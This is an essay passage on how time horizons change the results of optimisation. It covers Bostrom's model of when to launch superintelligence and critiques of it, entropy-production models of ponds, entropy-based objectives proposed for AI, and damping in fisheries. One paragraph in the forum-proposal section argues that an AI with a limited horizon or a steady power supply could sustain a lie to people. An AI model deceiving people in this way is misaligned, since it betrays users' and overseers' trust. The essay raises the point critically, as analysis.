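Experts broadly agree on five other topics, including vaccination and carbon emissions, and long-term weighting mostly moved votes towards the expert view. Support for restricting emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But every model's own view already matched the experts' on all five topics, so a general drift towards the model's own opinion would produce both results. The experiment can't separate that drift from better judgement about people's long-term interests.

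There were exceptions. Claude Sonnet's votes on the minimum wage moved away from its own view, and GPT-4o-mini's agreement with its own view on tariffs dropped from 64% to 3%, apparently because its estimates depended on the wording. Comparing delegates with trustees also changes the task as well as the time horizon, because the model switches from predicting votes to judging welfare. But Fulay and colleagues also varied α, and on the contested proposals, more weight on the long term brought the votes closer to the model's own view.

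One likely reason is that a biography is much better evidence about someone's next five years than about years 25 to 30 from now. A longer horizon therefore makes the result depend more on the model's general assumptions about what is good for people. This dependence matters more than the exact percentages, since the models are old by now and the voters were fictional. A longer horizon also gives more influence over the outcome to whoever supplies the forecasts for the later periods, where the evidence is weakest.

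### The best date to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies this kind of calculation to everyone now alive. He asks when people should launch AI that far exceeds human ability, if a launch might kill everyone but might also cure ageing. He adds up the expected remaining years of life of everyone now living.

In the basic model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, a yearly death rate m₀ of 1/40. After a successful launch, the rate drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old, m₁ = 1/1,400. A failed launch kills everyone at once. The risk of failure starts at some level and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching gives more expected years whenever the risk is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives 42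 expected years, compared with 40 without a launch.

If the risk is 50%, launching halves the expected number of survivors on the first day. Without a launch, ordinary deaths reduce the population year by year, and after a little over 28 years the expected number of survivors is higher with a launch than without. The difference stream changes sign once, so the preferred policy reverses only once as the horizon lengthens. Never launching wins if only the next 60 years count, and the two policies break even at a cut-off of about 66 years. With discounting and no cut-off, never launching wins at any rate above about 2.4% a year.

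When people can also choose to wait, the best time to launch is the moment the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + δ + a),

where δ is the rate of pure time preference and a is the rate at which the risk shrinks. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year and δ is zero, this threshold is 18.6%, whatever the risk was at the start. A δ of 3% lowers it to 15.1%. The table shows the resulting delays. All the figures are Bostrom's except the 9.2 years, which follows from his formula.

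| Starting risk, yearly cut in risk, quality of life after launch | δ = 0 | δ = 1.5% | δ = 3% | δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10%, same as now | 8 months | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 50%, 10%, same as now | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 50%, 1%, same as now | No delay | 3.0 years | 29.1 years | 55.7 years |
| 50%, 10%, twice as good | 9.2 years | 7.7 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |

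In the first three rows, caring less about the future means waiting longer to launch. The deaths from a failed launch would come at once, while most of the gain from a successful one lies centuries ahead, where discounting shrinks it. In the last row, caring less about the future means launching sooner, because life also becomes twice as good and part of that gain starts on the day of the launch. A higher discount rate can therefore delay the launch or bring it forward, depending on how soon the benefits begin.

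Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or ends it, which suggests that an extra decade means less to someone who already expects centuries. With δ at 3% and life twice as good after launch, a typical degree of risk aversion from health economics extends the 6.7-year wait to 8.4 years, and a high degree extends it to 9.0 years. At a starting risk of 20%, the best policy changes from launching at once to waiting 1.1 years with typical risk aversion, or 1.9 years with high.

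In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slows down again. In many scenarios the best plan is to finish the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly run pause could backfire, for example by driving the work underground or turning into a permanent ban.

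The averages hide large differences between people, because each person's horizon is their own remaining life. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, with no discounting and no change in the quality of life, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left should want a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. He points out that the old and the sick have most to gain from an early launch, and argues that giving priority to the worst-off would make the best launch date earlier.

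### Who falls outside the calculation

Bostrom says at the start that he leaves out everyone who isn't yet alive. This has the same effect as giving later years less weight. Without a launch, only about 8% of the people the model counts would still be alive in 100 years, and anyone born in the meantime has a weight of zero. Waiting therefore looks like a loss even when δ is zero, because the counted population shrinks by about 2.5% a year. If newborns counted as much as the people they replace, most of that loss would disappear. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that when future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction.

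The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects strongly to this restriction. He thinks stating it openly isn't enough, because Bostrom chose to publish this half of the analysis now and leave the other half for later. Readers in power may take the result as advice, while Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one point of view implies.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom's model measures how long and how well people live, but not what they want. Bostrom does consider that people care about their relatives, and concludes that the effects roughly cancel, since the young worry about their parents as much as the old worry about their grandchildren. But that covers only relatives who are already alive, and Häggström cares about later generations too. He also expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life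 of 1,000 years. Finally, he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström considers the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum before anyone takes such a risk.

Bostrom answered similar objections from readers in the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he doesn't hold this view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more complex view, so its implications are worth knowing. He also argued that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality.

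Bostrom replied that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but Häggström's point about consent still holds, because a gain in average life expectancy doesn't give anyone permission to take the risk on behalf of everyone else.

Another reader responded to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. The reader found the certain deaths horrifying but the 97% chance of extinction even worse, since a surviving 3% could at least rebuild. The model leaves out that difference because it doesn't count the survivors' descendants. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are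 acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing part of the population differently from letting technology advance.

The same reader also tested how much the result depends on leaving out future people. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for people now alive is eight months away and gives them about 1,120 years each. If they gave up just a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. Bostrom describes his calculation, which counts only people now alive, as one part of a wider moral view.

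## How the horizon changes what counts as order in a system

Someone has to choose a time horizon even for an aggregate objective measured in joules and degrees. Such an objective can look safer than welfare, which people disagree about how to measure, because it needs no judgement about whose wellbeing counts and anyone with the right instruments can check it. Several researchers have built models with such objectives, and in some of them the time horizon determines whether the best outcome looks more like a fire or a pond full of algae.

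### Entropy production

Entropy production measures how fast a system uses up energy that could have done work. Physicists call this usable energy free energy. A burning log turns the free energy of its wood into heat, which soon spreads out and can't drive anything else. For a chemical reaction, Vallino and Tsakalakis (2020), in *Phytoplankton Temporal Strategies Increase Entropy Production in a Marine Food Web Model*, give the rate as

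σ = −r · ΔG / T,

where r is the speed of the reaction, ΔG is the change in free energy per unit of reaction (negative if the reaction releases energy) and T is the temperature. Free energy that changes from one usable form to another doesn't count. When a plant stores sunlight as sugar, the stored part produces no entropy until something burns the sugar.

The rate at which a system produces entropy is different from the system's entropy, which people usually have in mind when they equate entropy with disorder. A system can be highly organised and still produce entropy quickly. Vallino and Tsakalakis add that a living system's order has little effect on how much entropy it produces.

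Joseph Vallino, a researcher at the Marine Biological Laboratory, models microbial communities as if they organised themselves to maximise entropy production. He reasons that if food goes uneaten, some organism will eventually arrive, adapt or evolve to eat it. A modeller can then predict which chemical reactions will occur in a pond without knowing which species live there. The principle is controversial, and Meysman and Bruers (2010), in *Ecosystem functioning and maximum entropy production*, noted that such claims about ecosystems had received little quantitative testing. Even if real microbes do not maximise anything, the models show how an optimiser with a fixed physical objective behaves differently when only the horizon changes.

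### Biomass as a stock

Suppose a few bacteria live in water that contains glucose and oxygen. At any instant, entropy production is highest if they burn all the glucose they take up, because glucose built into new cells keeps some of its free energy. If a predator is present, entropy production is even higher when the predator burns the bacteria too. Vallino and Tsakalakis compare this to a fire, since the free energy disappears as fast as possible and nothing grows.

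Over a longer interval, growth can increase total dissipation, because the reaction's speed is proportional to the amount of biomass. Building biomass therefore reduces dissipation now but allows more later. Suppose food is unlimited and each unit of biomass takes up one unit of food per period. One community burns everything it takes up, while another burns half and turns the rest into new biomass.

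| Periods counted | Food burned if the community never grows | Food burned if half goes into growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 56.7 |

The growing community overtakes the other in the fourth period. It could do even better by burning everything in the last counted period, an end effect like the one in the common-pool game.

Maximising entropy production over a whole interval yields at least as much entropy as maximising it at each moment, because the moment-by-moment path is one of the plans available. Vallino and his colleagues base a hypothesis about life on this result. A fire or a rolling rock takes the steepest way down at every moment and may get stuck, as when the rock lands in a ditch halfway down the hill. Organisms have evolved food stores, dormancy and daily clocks, which let them take a slower route that dissipates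 more in the end.

In *Use of Receding Horizon Optimal Control to Solve MaxEP-Based Biogeochemistry Problems* (2013), Huber, Algar and colleagues applied the idea to methane-eating microbes in a laboratory, whose gas supply they changed on a regular cycle. Their model agreed well with the experiment and produced more entropy when they lengthened its horizon.

### Six hours or three days at Siders Pond

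In *Using Maximum Entropy Production to Describe Microbial Biogeochemistry Over Time and Space*, Vallino and Huber (2018) describe a field test at Siders Pond, a coastal pond in Massachusetts about 15 metres deep. Salt water enters at the bottom and keeps the pond permanently layered, with oxygen near the surface and hydrogen sulfide below. They took samples at eight depths, seven times over 24 hours in June 2015, then simulated the pond with eight groups of organisms and 28 reactions.

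A conventional model of this kind would need 89 biological parameters, such as maximum growth rates. Vallino and Huber instead determined how the organisms grow and which reactions they carry out by maximising entropy production, which left only one biological parameter, the length of the time window over which the model maximised it. They tried windows of 0.25 days and 3 days, working through the simulated weeks one window after another.

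The table gives the typical gap between model and pond (the root mean squared error) for each of the nine quantities compared. Light is in micromoles of photons per square metre per second, chlorophyll in micrograms per litre and the rest in micromoles per litre.

| Quantity | Error, 0.25-day window | Error, 3-day window | Effect of the longer window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 484 | 189 | 61% smaller |
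| Chlorophyll | 32.9 | 24.4 | 26% smaller |
| Hydrogen sulfide | 2,500 | 2,280 | 9% smaller |
| Dissolved inorganic carbon | 6,050 | 5,610 | 7% smaller |
| Sulfate | 3,650 | 3,390 | 7% smaller |
| Dissolved organic carbon | 388 | 361 | 7% smaller |
| Phosphate | 4.69 | 4.88 | 4% larger |
| Particulate organic carbon | 167 | 198 | 19% larger |
| Dissolved oxygen | 137 | 212 | 55% larger |

The three-day window fitted better than the six-hour window on six of the nine, and Vallino and Huber conclude that the microbes have evolved to work over more than six hours. This is weak evidence, though, since four of the six improvements were below 10%. The longer window also produced an algal bloom near the surface, which students had seen in the pond over several years. The shorter window was clearly better for oxygen. It put the start of the oxygen-free water at 6 metres and the longer window put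 it at 10, while the pond's was at about 8. Both windows badly underestimated hydrogen sulfide, which reached 7,000 micromoles per litre in the pond but only 900 and 2,100 in the simulations. One day of samples from one pond can't show that three days is right, only that it fits better than six hours. Vallino and Huber say they don't know the right window. They suspect it depends on how far ahead evolution has equipped organisms to predict, and they note that microbes in earlier experiments coped well with 20-day cycles, although bacteria typically turn over within hours.

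The two windows also produced different ponds. With the 3-day window, phytoplankton (drifting organisms that photosynthesise, such as algae) reached 20 millimoles per cubic metre. With the 0.25-day window they never exceeded 0.1, because over six hours the water turned more sunlight into heat than a little extra phytoplankton could. The short window instead favoured green sulfur bacteria, which photosynthesise without producing oxygen, in the deeper water. It also led to more than four times the concentration of grazers that live on oxygen.

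Over the same six simulated days, the pond produced 36.5 gigajoules per kelvin of entropy with the 3-day window and 21.3 with the 0.25-day window. A sterile pond would have produced 12.4. Most of the extra entropy under the 3-day window came from living matter near the surface that blocked light and turned it into heat. Chemical reactions produced more entropy under the 0.25-day window.

### Two years with a carbon store

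The 2020 model looks more closely at what a stock adds. Vallino and Tsakalakis simulated a pond one metre deep with one type each of phytoplankton, bacterium and consumer, and searched for the traits that maximised entropy production over two years. They did this under three sets of rules for the phytoplankton:

- If the phytoplankton had to keep a fixed chemical composition as they grew, the pond produced 3.98 megajoules per kelvin.
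- If they could store carbon for later use, it produced 18.95.
- If they also had a daily clock, so that they could fix carbon by day and grow by night, it produced 19.74.

Sunlight could have supplied at most about 27. The carbon store accounted for most of the difference because it makes cells larger, so they block more light. Nitrogen was scarce and limited the growth of new cells, but stored carbon contains no nitrogen.

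In all three cases the best solution kept the consumers from growing, so the highest-scoring pond had no working population of grazers. An ecologist who valued a full food web would not call that pond the best ordered. The study used a two-year horizon throughout and did not compare its results with field data, so the results concern the value of storage under a long horizon and can't help anyone choose between horizons.

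### A disputed formulation

Boundaries in space raise the same difficulty as boundaries in time. *Differences and implications in biogeochemistry from maximizing entropy production locally versus globally* (Vallino, 2011) models a column of water as two boxes and finds that maximising over both together can produce more entropy than maximising in each box separately. The joint approach failed at Siders Pond because water and sediment eventually absorb all the light whatever lives there, so countless different versions of the pond would produce the same maximum total. Vallino and Huber had to maximise separately at each of ten depths.

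The journal published the reviews of the 2011 paper. In *Reviewer's Comments*, one anonymous referee called the draft "marred by serious errors" and objected that Vallino had not said clearly where the system ended, had left out the entropy produced by mixing between the boxes, and had used inconsistent units. The referee did not go on to examine the results.

In *Response to Reviewer 2 comments* (2011), Vallino accepted the point about the boundary, added the mixing terms and recomputed the solutions, which barely changed. He rejected the complaints about units, explaining that the model follows the oceanographers' convention of calculating everything per square metre of water column. He seems right, since the area is the same in every term and cancels out. He was also right to reject the referee's doubts about his free-energy formula, which includes a term that is standard in chemistry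 textbooks.

In the last comment, the referee pointed out that no theory supports maximum entropy production in systems that are still changing. Vallino agreed that there is no accepted theory, though he had published a hypothesis. In a steady state, entropy production is the same in every period, so a longer window multiplies all the totals equally and doesn't change the ranking of steady states. When a system changes over time, the length of the window can change the ranking, and there is no accepted theory for choosing that length.

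### Keeping possible futures open

In 2013 the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed a different physical objective, which they called a causal entropic force. It pushes a system towards states from which many different futures are possible. In symbols,

F = T_c · ∇S_c(X, τ),

where X is the present state, S_c is the entropy of all the paths the system could follow during the next τ units of time, and T_c sets the strength of the push. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which S_c rises fastest. In their simulations, a particle in a box moved to the centre, and a cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it balanced.

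The formula explicitly includes the horizon τ, and changing it can change the direction of the push. Suppose one room has four exits, each leading to a dead end. A second room has a single exit into a passage two moves long, after which every junction offers two ways on. If all paths are equally likely, their entropy is the logarithm of their number, so the push is toward the room with more paths within the horizon.

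| Moves ahead (τ) | Paths from the first room | Paths from the second room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 256 |

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in *The New Yorker* that intelligent behaviour often means giving up options. An ape offered a grape or a piece of cucumber takes the grape, and people who marry deliberately limit their future options. A longer horizon τ doesn't answer this objection, because the window moves forward with the present and using an option never counts for more than having it. Hutter describes a similar case, in which an agent always waits one more period before collecting its reward.

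### Two proposals for AI

Some people have suggested order as a goal for AI itself. One proposal on an online forum describes societies and AI systems as structures that try to minimise entropy, which it equates with disorder, suffering and waste. Its score is the rate at which complexity grows, multiplied by efficiency and coherence and divided by "entropic waste". The proposal also sets hard limits against any action that pushes one individual's entropy above a critical level or ends another agent's conscious existence.

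The formula specifies no time horizon, since it has no sum over time and no cut-off date. Suppose a town can replace its heating system. The new system would create 20 units of waste in the first year and 5 in each later year, while the old one creates 10 every year. If everything else in the score is equal, keeping the old system scores better over one or two years, the options tie over three, and replacing it scores better over four or more.

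The proposal's argument that an AI would not deceive people relies on an endless horizon. It assumes that the energy needed to keep up a lie grows in proportion to time and must eventually exceed any limit. An AI with a shorter horizon could have enough energy to keep up the lie until that horizon ended. Even over an endless horizon, a total that grows in proportion to time means that the lie uses energy at a constant rate, which an AI with a steady power supply could sustain.

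If "entropic waste" means entropy production, an objective that penalizes it also favors the sterile version of Siders Pond, which produces less entropy than either living version. The reward for complexity might outweigh this, depending on how complexity is measured, but the limits that protect conscious agents would not protect algae.

Another forum proposal defines goodness as a smooth increase in the universe's negentropy, the opposite of entropy. Its author associates negentropy with life, diversity and complexity, but the proposal too gives no end date and no weights. One reader replied that if negentropy is just entropy with a minus sign, turning nebulae into bacteria or even paperclips would count as good. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system also never falls. If that holds for the universe as a whole, no policy can increase negentropy defined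 this way, and an optimiser could at best slow its loss over any horizon, for example by preventing life from using up free energy.

If negentropy instead means the amount of complex structure, the stock that matters is stored fuel. An optimiser with a short horizon would burn fuel quickly to build as much as it could before the period ended, while one with a long horizon would save fuel to maintain and repair what it had built. The word "smooth" limits this choice but doesn't settle it. If "smooth" means that the amount of structure may never fall, the optimiser could not accept even a brief loss for a larger gain, such as demolishing an unsafe dam to build a better one.

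## How steady short-term readings can lead to later collapse

A demand for smooth progress, like the one in the negentropy proposal, also depends on a time horizon. People usually call a system stable if its readings have low variance, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Someone has to choose how many years the calculation covers, and a short period misses slow changes.

Suppose fishery A's catch alternates every year between 8 and 12 tonnes, while fishery B's alternates every decade between 7 and 13 tonnes a year. For each window length, the table gives the variance in annual catch within a window, averaged over all windows of that length.

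| Window, in years | Fishery A | Fishery B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 9.0 |

B is steadier over windows of up to six years, while A is steadier over windows of seven years or more. An optimiser rewarded for low variance over four years would earn more reward by replacing A's yearly swings with B's slow ones.

### Three ecosystems managed for steadiness

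In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) simulated managers who make that exchange. The managers try to reduce variance over two to four years, a period the researchers compare to election cycles, terms in office and agency programmes. Each of the three models has a threshold beyond which the ecosystem shifts to a worse state and may not recover.

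The first model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, which receives phosphorus, a nutrient that feeds algae. Below 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre a year, the water stays clear. Between 1.47 and 1.84 grams, phosphorus cycles between the sediment and the water, and above 1.84 grams the lake stays murky, with algal blooms. The simulated manager runs a sewage plant and slightly adjusts its discharge to offset recent shocks. These adjustments reduced the variance of phosphorus in the water over periods shorter than about six years but increased it over longer ones. As a result, the lake left its clear state at a lower phosphorus load than it did without the adjustments.

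In the fish model, the population has a healthy level and a collapsed level, with a tipping point in between. Heavier fishing brings the healthy level closer to the tipping point until the two meet and the population collapses. Carpenter and colleagues modeled one manager who smoothed the environmental shocks and another who smoothed the catch. The population collapsed at a lower harvest rate under both managers than it did without smoothing. Smoothing the catch also raised the average harvest slightly, which contributed to the earlier collapse in that case.

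The third model is a dry grassland that can turn into woodland when overgrazing coincides with drought. Managers can steady the amount of grass by burning, cutting or poisoning woody plants. Without such management, grass declined gradually as cattle numbers rose. When managers reduced its short-term variance, it disappeared at a lower cattle density. Carpenter and colleagues also tried the opposite policy, which allowed larger yearly swings in order to reduce slower ones. Grass then stayed plentiful across the whole range of cattle densities.

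Slow swings are more dangerous than fast ones because stocks carry over from year to year. Suppose 80% of any shortfall in a fish population remains a year later. A bad year removes 1,000 tonnes, a good year adds 1,000, and the population collapses if it falls 3,000 tonnes below normal. If good and bad years alternate, the population never falls more than 1,000 tonnes below normal. Five bad years in a row take it about 3,400 tonnes below normal and it collapses, even though each bad year removes the same amount as when they alternated with good ones.

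### The waterbed effect

A theorem describes the trade-off between fast and slow swings in linear systems, where responses are proportional to their causes. It goes back to the engineer Hendrik Bode's work in the 1930s. Brock and Durlauf (2004), in *Elements of a Theory of Design Limits to Optimal Policy*, apply a version for systems that managers adjust at regular intervals, such as once a year.

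Each year brings a new shock, ε_t, that the manager can't predict. The manager can respond only afterwards, so the shock affects that year's reading in full. In later years, the manager's rule can change how much of the shock remains. Measured from its normal level, the reading is therefore

x_t = ε_t + c_1·ε_{t−1} + c_2·ε_{t−2} + …

The rule can change c_1, c_2 and so on, but the coefficient of ε_t is always 1.

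Mathematicians can break any such series down into cycles of different lengths. At frequency ω, the variance is proportional to |C(ω)|², where

C(ω) = 1 + c_1·e^{−iω} + c_2·e^{−2iω} + …

The logarithm of C(ω) expands into a constant, ln 1, plus terms in e^{−iω}, e^{−2iω} and so on. Over the full range of frequencies, each of these terms goes through complete cycles and averages out to zero. The constant is also zero, so the average of ln |C(ω)|² is zero whatever the rule. (The expansion works if past readings are enough to reconstruct the past shocks.)

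Let S(ω) be the factor by which a rule multiplies the size of the swings at frequency ω, compared with no management. If the system is stable both with and without management, then

∫ ln S(ω)² dω = 0, with the integral running from −π to π.

A rule that makes S less than 1 at some frequencies must make it greater than 1 at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another.

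Suppose the unmanaged readings are just the yearly shocks, with a variance of 1. A manager who dislikes sudden changes adjusts the system so that half of each year's deviation carries over into the next. The variance of the year-to-year changes falls from 2 to 1.33, but the variance of the readings rises from 1 to 1.33. The next table shows how the effect depends on the length of the cycle.

| Length of cycle | Variance relative to no management |
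|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.44 |
| 4 years | 0.80 |
| 6 years | 1.33 |
| 10 years | 2.27 |
| 50 years | 3.88 |

Cycles shorter than about 4.8 years shrink while longer ones grow, so a manager who looked only at yearly changes would count this as a success.

Under the theorem, the average logarithm of the variance stays fixed, but the total variance does not, so some damping does reduce the total. Suppose instead that half of each deviation carries over naturally and the manager cancels that carryover. Total variance then falls from 1.33 to 1. The variance of the slowest swings falls to a quarter of its former level, while the variance of two-year swings more than doubles. Brock and Durlauf show that, in general, the rule with the lowest total variance removes everything predictable and leaves only the new shocks.

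If the system is unstable without control, the integral is positive, so the increases outweigh the reductions. Stein (2003), a control engineer, illustrates this with a stick balanced on a hand. A long stick is easy to balance, but a very short one is impossible because it falls too fast for human reactions. He also compares control design to digging a ditch, since the dirt has to go somewhere. In theory, an engineer could spread the increases thinly over an endless range of high frequencies, but real equipment responds reliably only up to some limit. A manager who acts once a year has even less room to spread them, because yearly readings can't show cycles shorter than two years.

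The theorem does not cover the lake, the fish or the grassland, because a system with a threshold isn't linear. Carpenter and colleagues say that no equally complete theory exists for nonlinear systems. Their simulations show that damping can make a collapse happen sooner, but nobody has proved that it always does.

### Interest rates and slow swings in output

Central banks raise and lower interest rates partly to steady inflation and output. In *Design Limits and Dynamic Policy Analysis*, Brock, Durlauf and Rondina (2008) compared rules estimated from the decisions of past chairs of the US Federal Reserve with the Taylor rule, a standard formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and output. They first used a model in which people don't anticipate policy.

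In this model, the total variance of output was 5.4 under Paul Volcker's rule and 5.6 under the Taylor rule. The totals are close because Volcker's rule reduced the variance from 2.2 to 1.6 for cycles of two to eight years but raised it from 3.0 to 3.5 for longer cycles. In return, the variance of inflation over the longer cycles fell from 11.0 to 8.4.

The trade-off can disappear when people anticipate the rule. Unlike the central bank, they can react to a shock in the period when it arrives, and a credible rule influences how they react. Brock and colleagues prove that in such systems a rule can reduce variance at every frequency. In their second model, which includes expectations, Alan Greenspan's rule cut the variance of output by more than half over both shorter and longer cycles compared with the Taylor rule, while inflation was about as variable under either rule. Neither model has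 a threshold, so these results cover volatility but not collapse.

### Lost information, hidden warnings and lost tolerance

Carpenter and colleagues name four ways that damping can make an ecosystem fragile. Their simulations demonstrate one, the shift in the load or harvest at which the system collapses. They rely on earlier research for the other three.

Managers who keep a system such as a lake within a narrow range of conditions learn little about how it behaves outside that range. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2019) reports a similar problem in a model of human foragers. Where seasons vary little, splitting the land into separate territories lets a larger population eat consistently. But the groups give up information about resources elsewhere and become more vulnerable to disturbances that unfold over decades or centuries.

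Damping can also hide a warning. Many systems recover more slowly from shocks as they approach a threshold, so their variance rises and their swings get longer. In the linear example, raising the natural carry-over from 50% to 90% increases the variance from 1.33 to 5.26. If a manager cancels the carry-over, the variance is 1 in both cases and the readings look equally healthy. But the variance of the corrections more than triples, from 0.25 to 0.81, so someone who recorded the corrections as well as the readings could notice the change.

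Moderate stress can build tolerance, so a system without it can be left unprepared. Carpenter and colleagues cite the Pumpa irrigation system in Nepal, which became well tuned to particular variations in weather and water supply but vulnerable to long-term changes in climate and water management.

Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Don't fence me in* uses river levees as an example but gives no data. Levees prevent routine floods, so people build on the floodplain, and a flood that breaks through destroys more than before. Suppose a town floods one year in ten, at a cost of €10 million each time. A levee that cuts the risk to one year in a hundred lowers the average yearly loss from €1 million to €100,000. If the town then grows until a flood would cost more than €100 million, the average loss is higher than before the levee. Even so, there is a 61% chance of no flood in 50 years. The new homes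 and businesses also have value, so higher flood losses alone don't make the levee a mistake.

Fire suppression can have a similar effect in forests where small fires used to burn off dead wood. Each fire that crews put out leaves more fuel for a later one. Both the fuel and the buildings on the floodplain are stocks that grow while the yearly count of disasters stays low.

### Quotas that change only a little each year

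Many fisheries limit how much the catch quota may change from one year to the next. *Tradeoffs of managing cod as a sustainable resource in fluctuating environments* (Goto, Filin and colleagues, 2021) tested such limits in a simulation of Barents Sea cod, which Norway and Russia manage together. The model draws on 27 years of monitoring data and includes sea temperature, the supply of capelin (a small fish that cod eat) and cannibalism, since adult cod eat more young cod when capelin are scarce.

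With no limit on quota changes, or a limit of 30% or more, the chance of the spawning stock falling below 220,000 tonnes was less than 2%. Tighter limits raised that chance to as much as 6.5%, above the 5% that managers consider acceptable. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers ran only 25 simulations per limit, but they could trace the cause of the higher risk. When the stock began to shrink, the limit kept the quota high, so boats took a growing share of the remaining fish. Once the spawning stock fell below 460,000 tonnes, the rule suspended the limit and fishing dropped sharply. Fishing pressure and cod numbers therefore moved increasingly out of step, which made both swing more widely.

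Average catches rose by 10% to 22% under the tighter limits. An objective that counted only total catch would therefore favour those limits, despite the higher risk.

When Goto and colleagues removed cannibalism from the model, the catch varied by less than 2% a year, so the same 10% limit never took effect and did no harm. An official evaluation in 2016 had found that the management rules reduced the variability of the catch, but it assumed a constant environment and so left out much of the variation that would occur in practice.

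In *Comparing alternative harvest strategies to address robustness to recruitment variability and uncertainty*, Zahner, Goethel and colleagues (2025) tested ten strategies for Alaskan sablefish, a long-lived species that produces a few huge generations of young between long, poor stretches. They simulated each strategy 200 times over 75 years. In two scenarios based on past patterns, limiting quota changes to 5% a year gave an average catch similar to that of the current rule, with much less variation. In a third scenario, very few young fish appeared for 20 years, and no strategy prevented the decline. The 5% limit increased the risk to the stock during this collapse. It also kept catches low for years afterwards because quotas could grow only slowly, though the fish population recovered slightly faster.

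A fixed catch is the most extreme form of this damping. A catch of 200 tonnes a year takes 20% of a 1,000-tonne stock, but 40% if the stock halves. *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty* (2024) compared fixed catches with fixed harvest rates in a simulated fishery as the sea warmed. Under fixed catches, the risk varied less over time but was much higher, and its median never fell below 75% after 2035.

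All these fishery results come from simulations. *Harvested populations are more variable only in more variable environments* (2016), a laboratory study of invertebrates, found that harvesting increased population variance only when the environment also varied. This supports the idea that the pattern of environmental variation matters, but the experiment did not test damping.

### When damping is harmless

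Predictability has value. *A Concept of Bayesian Regulation in Fisheries Management* (2014) lists some benefits of steadier fishing: catches that match what processing plants can handle, more stable jobs and fewer years with too many boats. Sudden booms can be harmful. In Alaska's sablefish fishery, a run of strong generations began in 2014. The recommended catch then rose by 325%, the extra fish flooded the market and prices fell steeply.

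Many systems also have no threshold close enough for slow swings to reach. Gilarranz (2022) analysed 1,015 lakes worldwide and found that few had gone through an abrupt, lasting shift, though such shifts are becoming more common. A lake that hasn't shifted may still have a threshold, but the finding suggests that most lakes are not about to cross one. Without a threshold, damping may do no harm beyond making the slow swings larger, which people may accept in return for steadier years.

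Where there is a threshold, much depends on whether the manager can react as fast as the system changes. If a quota can be cut by at most 5% a year, halving it takes 14 years, compared with seven years at 10% and two at 30%. The simulated cod stock rose and fell in cycles of about nine years, so a decline lasted four or five. That is enough time to halve the quota under a 30% limit but not under a 10% limit. This roughly matches the point at which Goto and colleagues saw the risk increase.

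Which swings the manager removes also matters. A limit on yearly changes keeps catches high in bad years by taking a larger share of a shrinking stock. Zahner and colleagues also tested a fixed cap of 25,000 tonnes a year, which reduces catches only in good years and leaves the extra fish in the sea. In two of the three scenarios, including the one with the 20-year collapse, average catches were very similar to those under the current rule and varied much less from year to year.

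A longer window would reveal the slow swings, but observing five 20-year cycles takes a century, and a lake could become murky long before then. Measuring the stocks directly is faster. Phosphorus builds up in the sediment of Lake Mendota before the water changes, so a manager who samples it can detect the risk while the water is still clear.

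## Short-sighted and far-sighted optimisers under the same objective

A manager who measures the phosphorus in a lake's sediment must also look far enough ahead to act on the measurement. An optimiser's foresight is the number of periods it looks ahead when it chooses, and it can differ from the time horizon of the objective. A ministry might judge a fishery on its total catch over 20 years, while the official who sets the quota thinks only about this season.

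When an optimiser with a foresight of k periods makes a choice in period t, it considers periods t to t + k − 1. If the objective covers only periods up to T, the optimiser also ignores everything after T. Only effects up to period t + k − 1 or period T, whichever comes first, can influence the choice.

In the common-pool game, restraint earns each agent 2 per round, while stripping a full pool earns 4 once. A planner that looks only one round ahead therefore strips the pool in round 1. Looking two rounds ahead is enough to prevent this. The table gives the catch per agent over the first 20 rounds and the state of the pool afterwards.

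| Foresight | Objective counts 20 rounds | Objective counts 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 4, pool empty | 4, pool empty |
| Two rounds or more | 42, pool empty | 40, pool full |

With a 20-round objective, better foresight raises the catch tenfold but still leaves no fish at the end, because the planner can account for the fact that catches after round 20 don't count.

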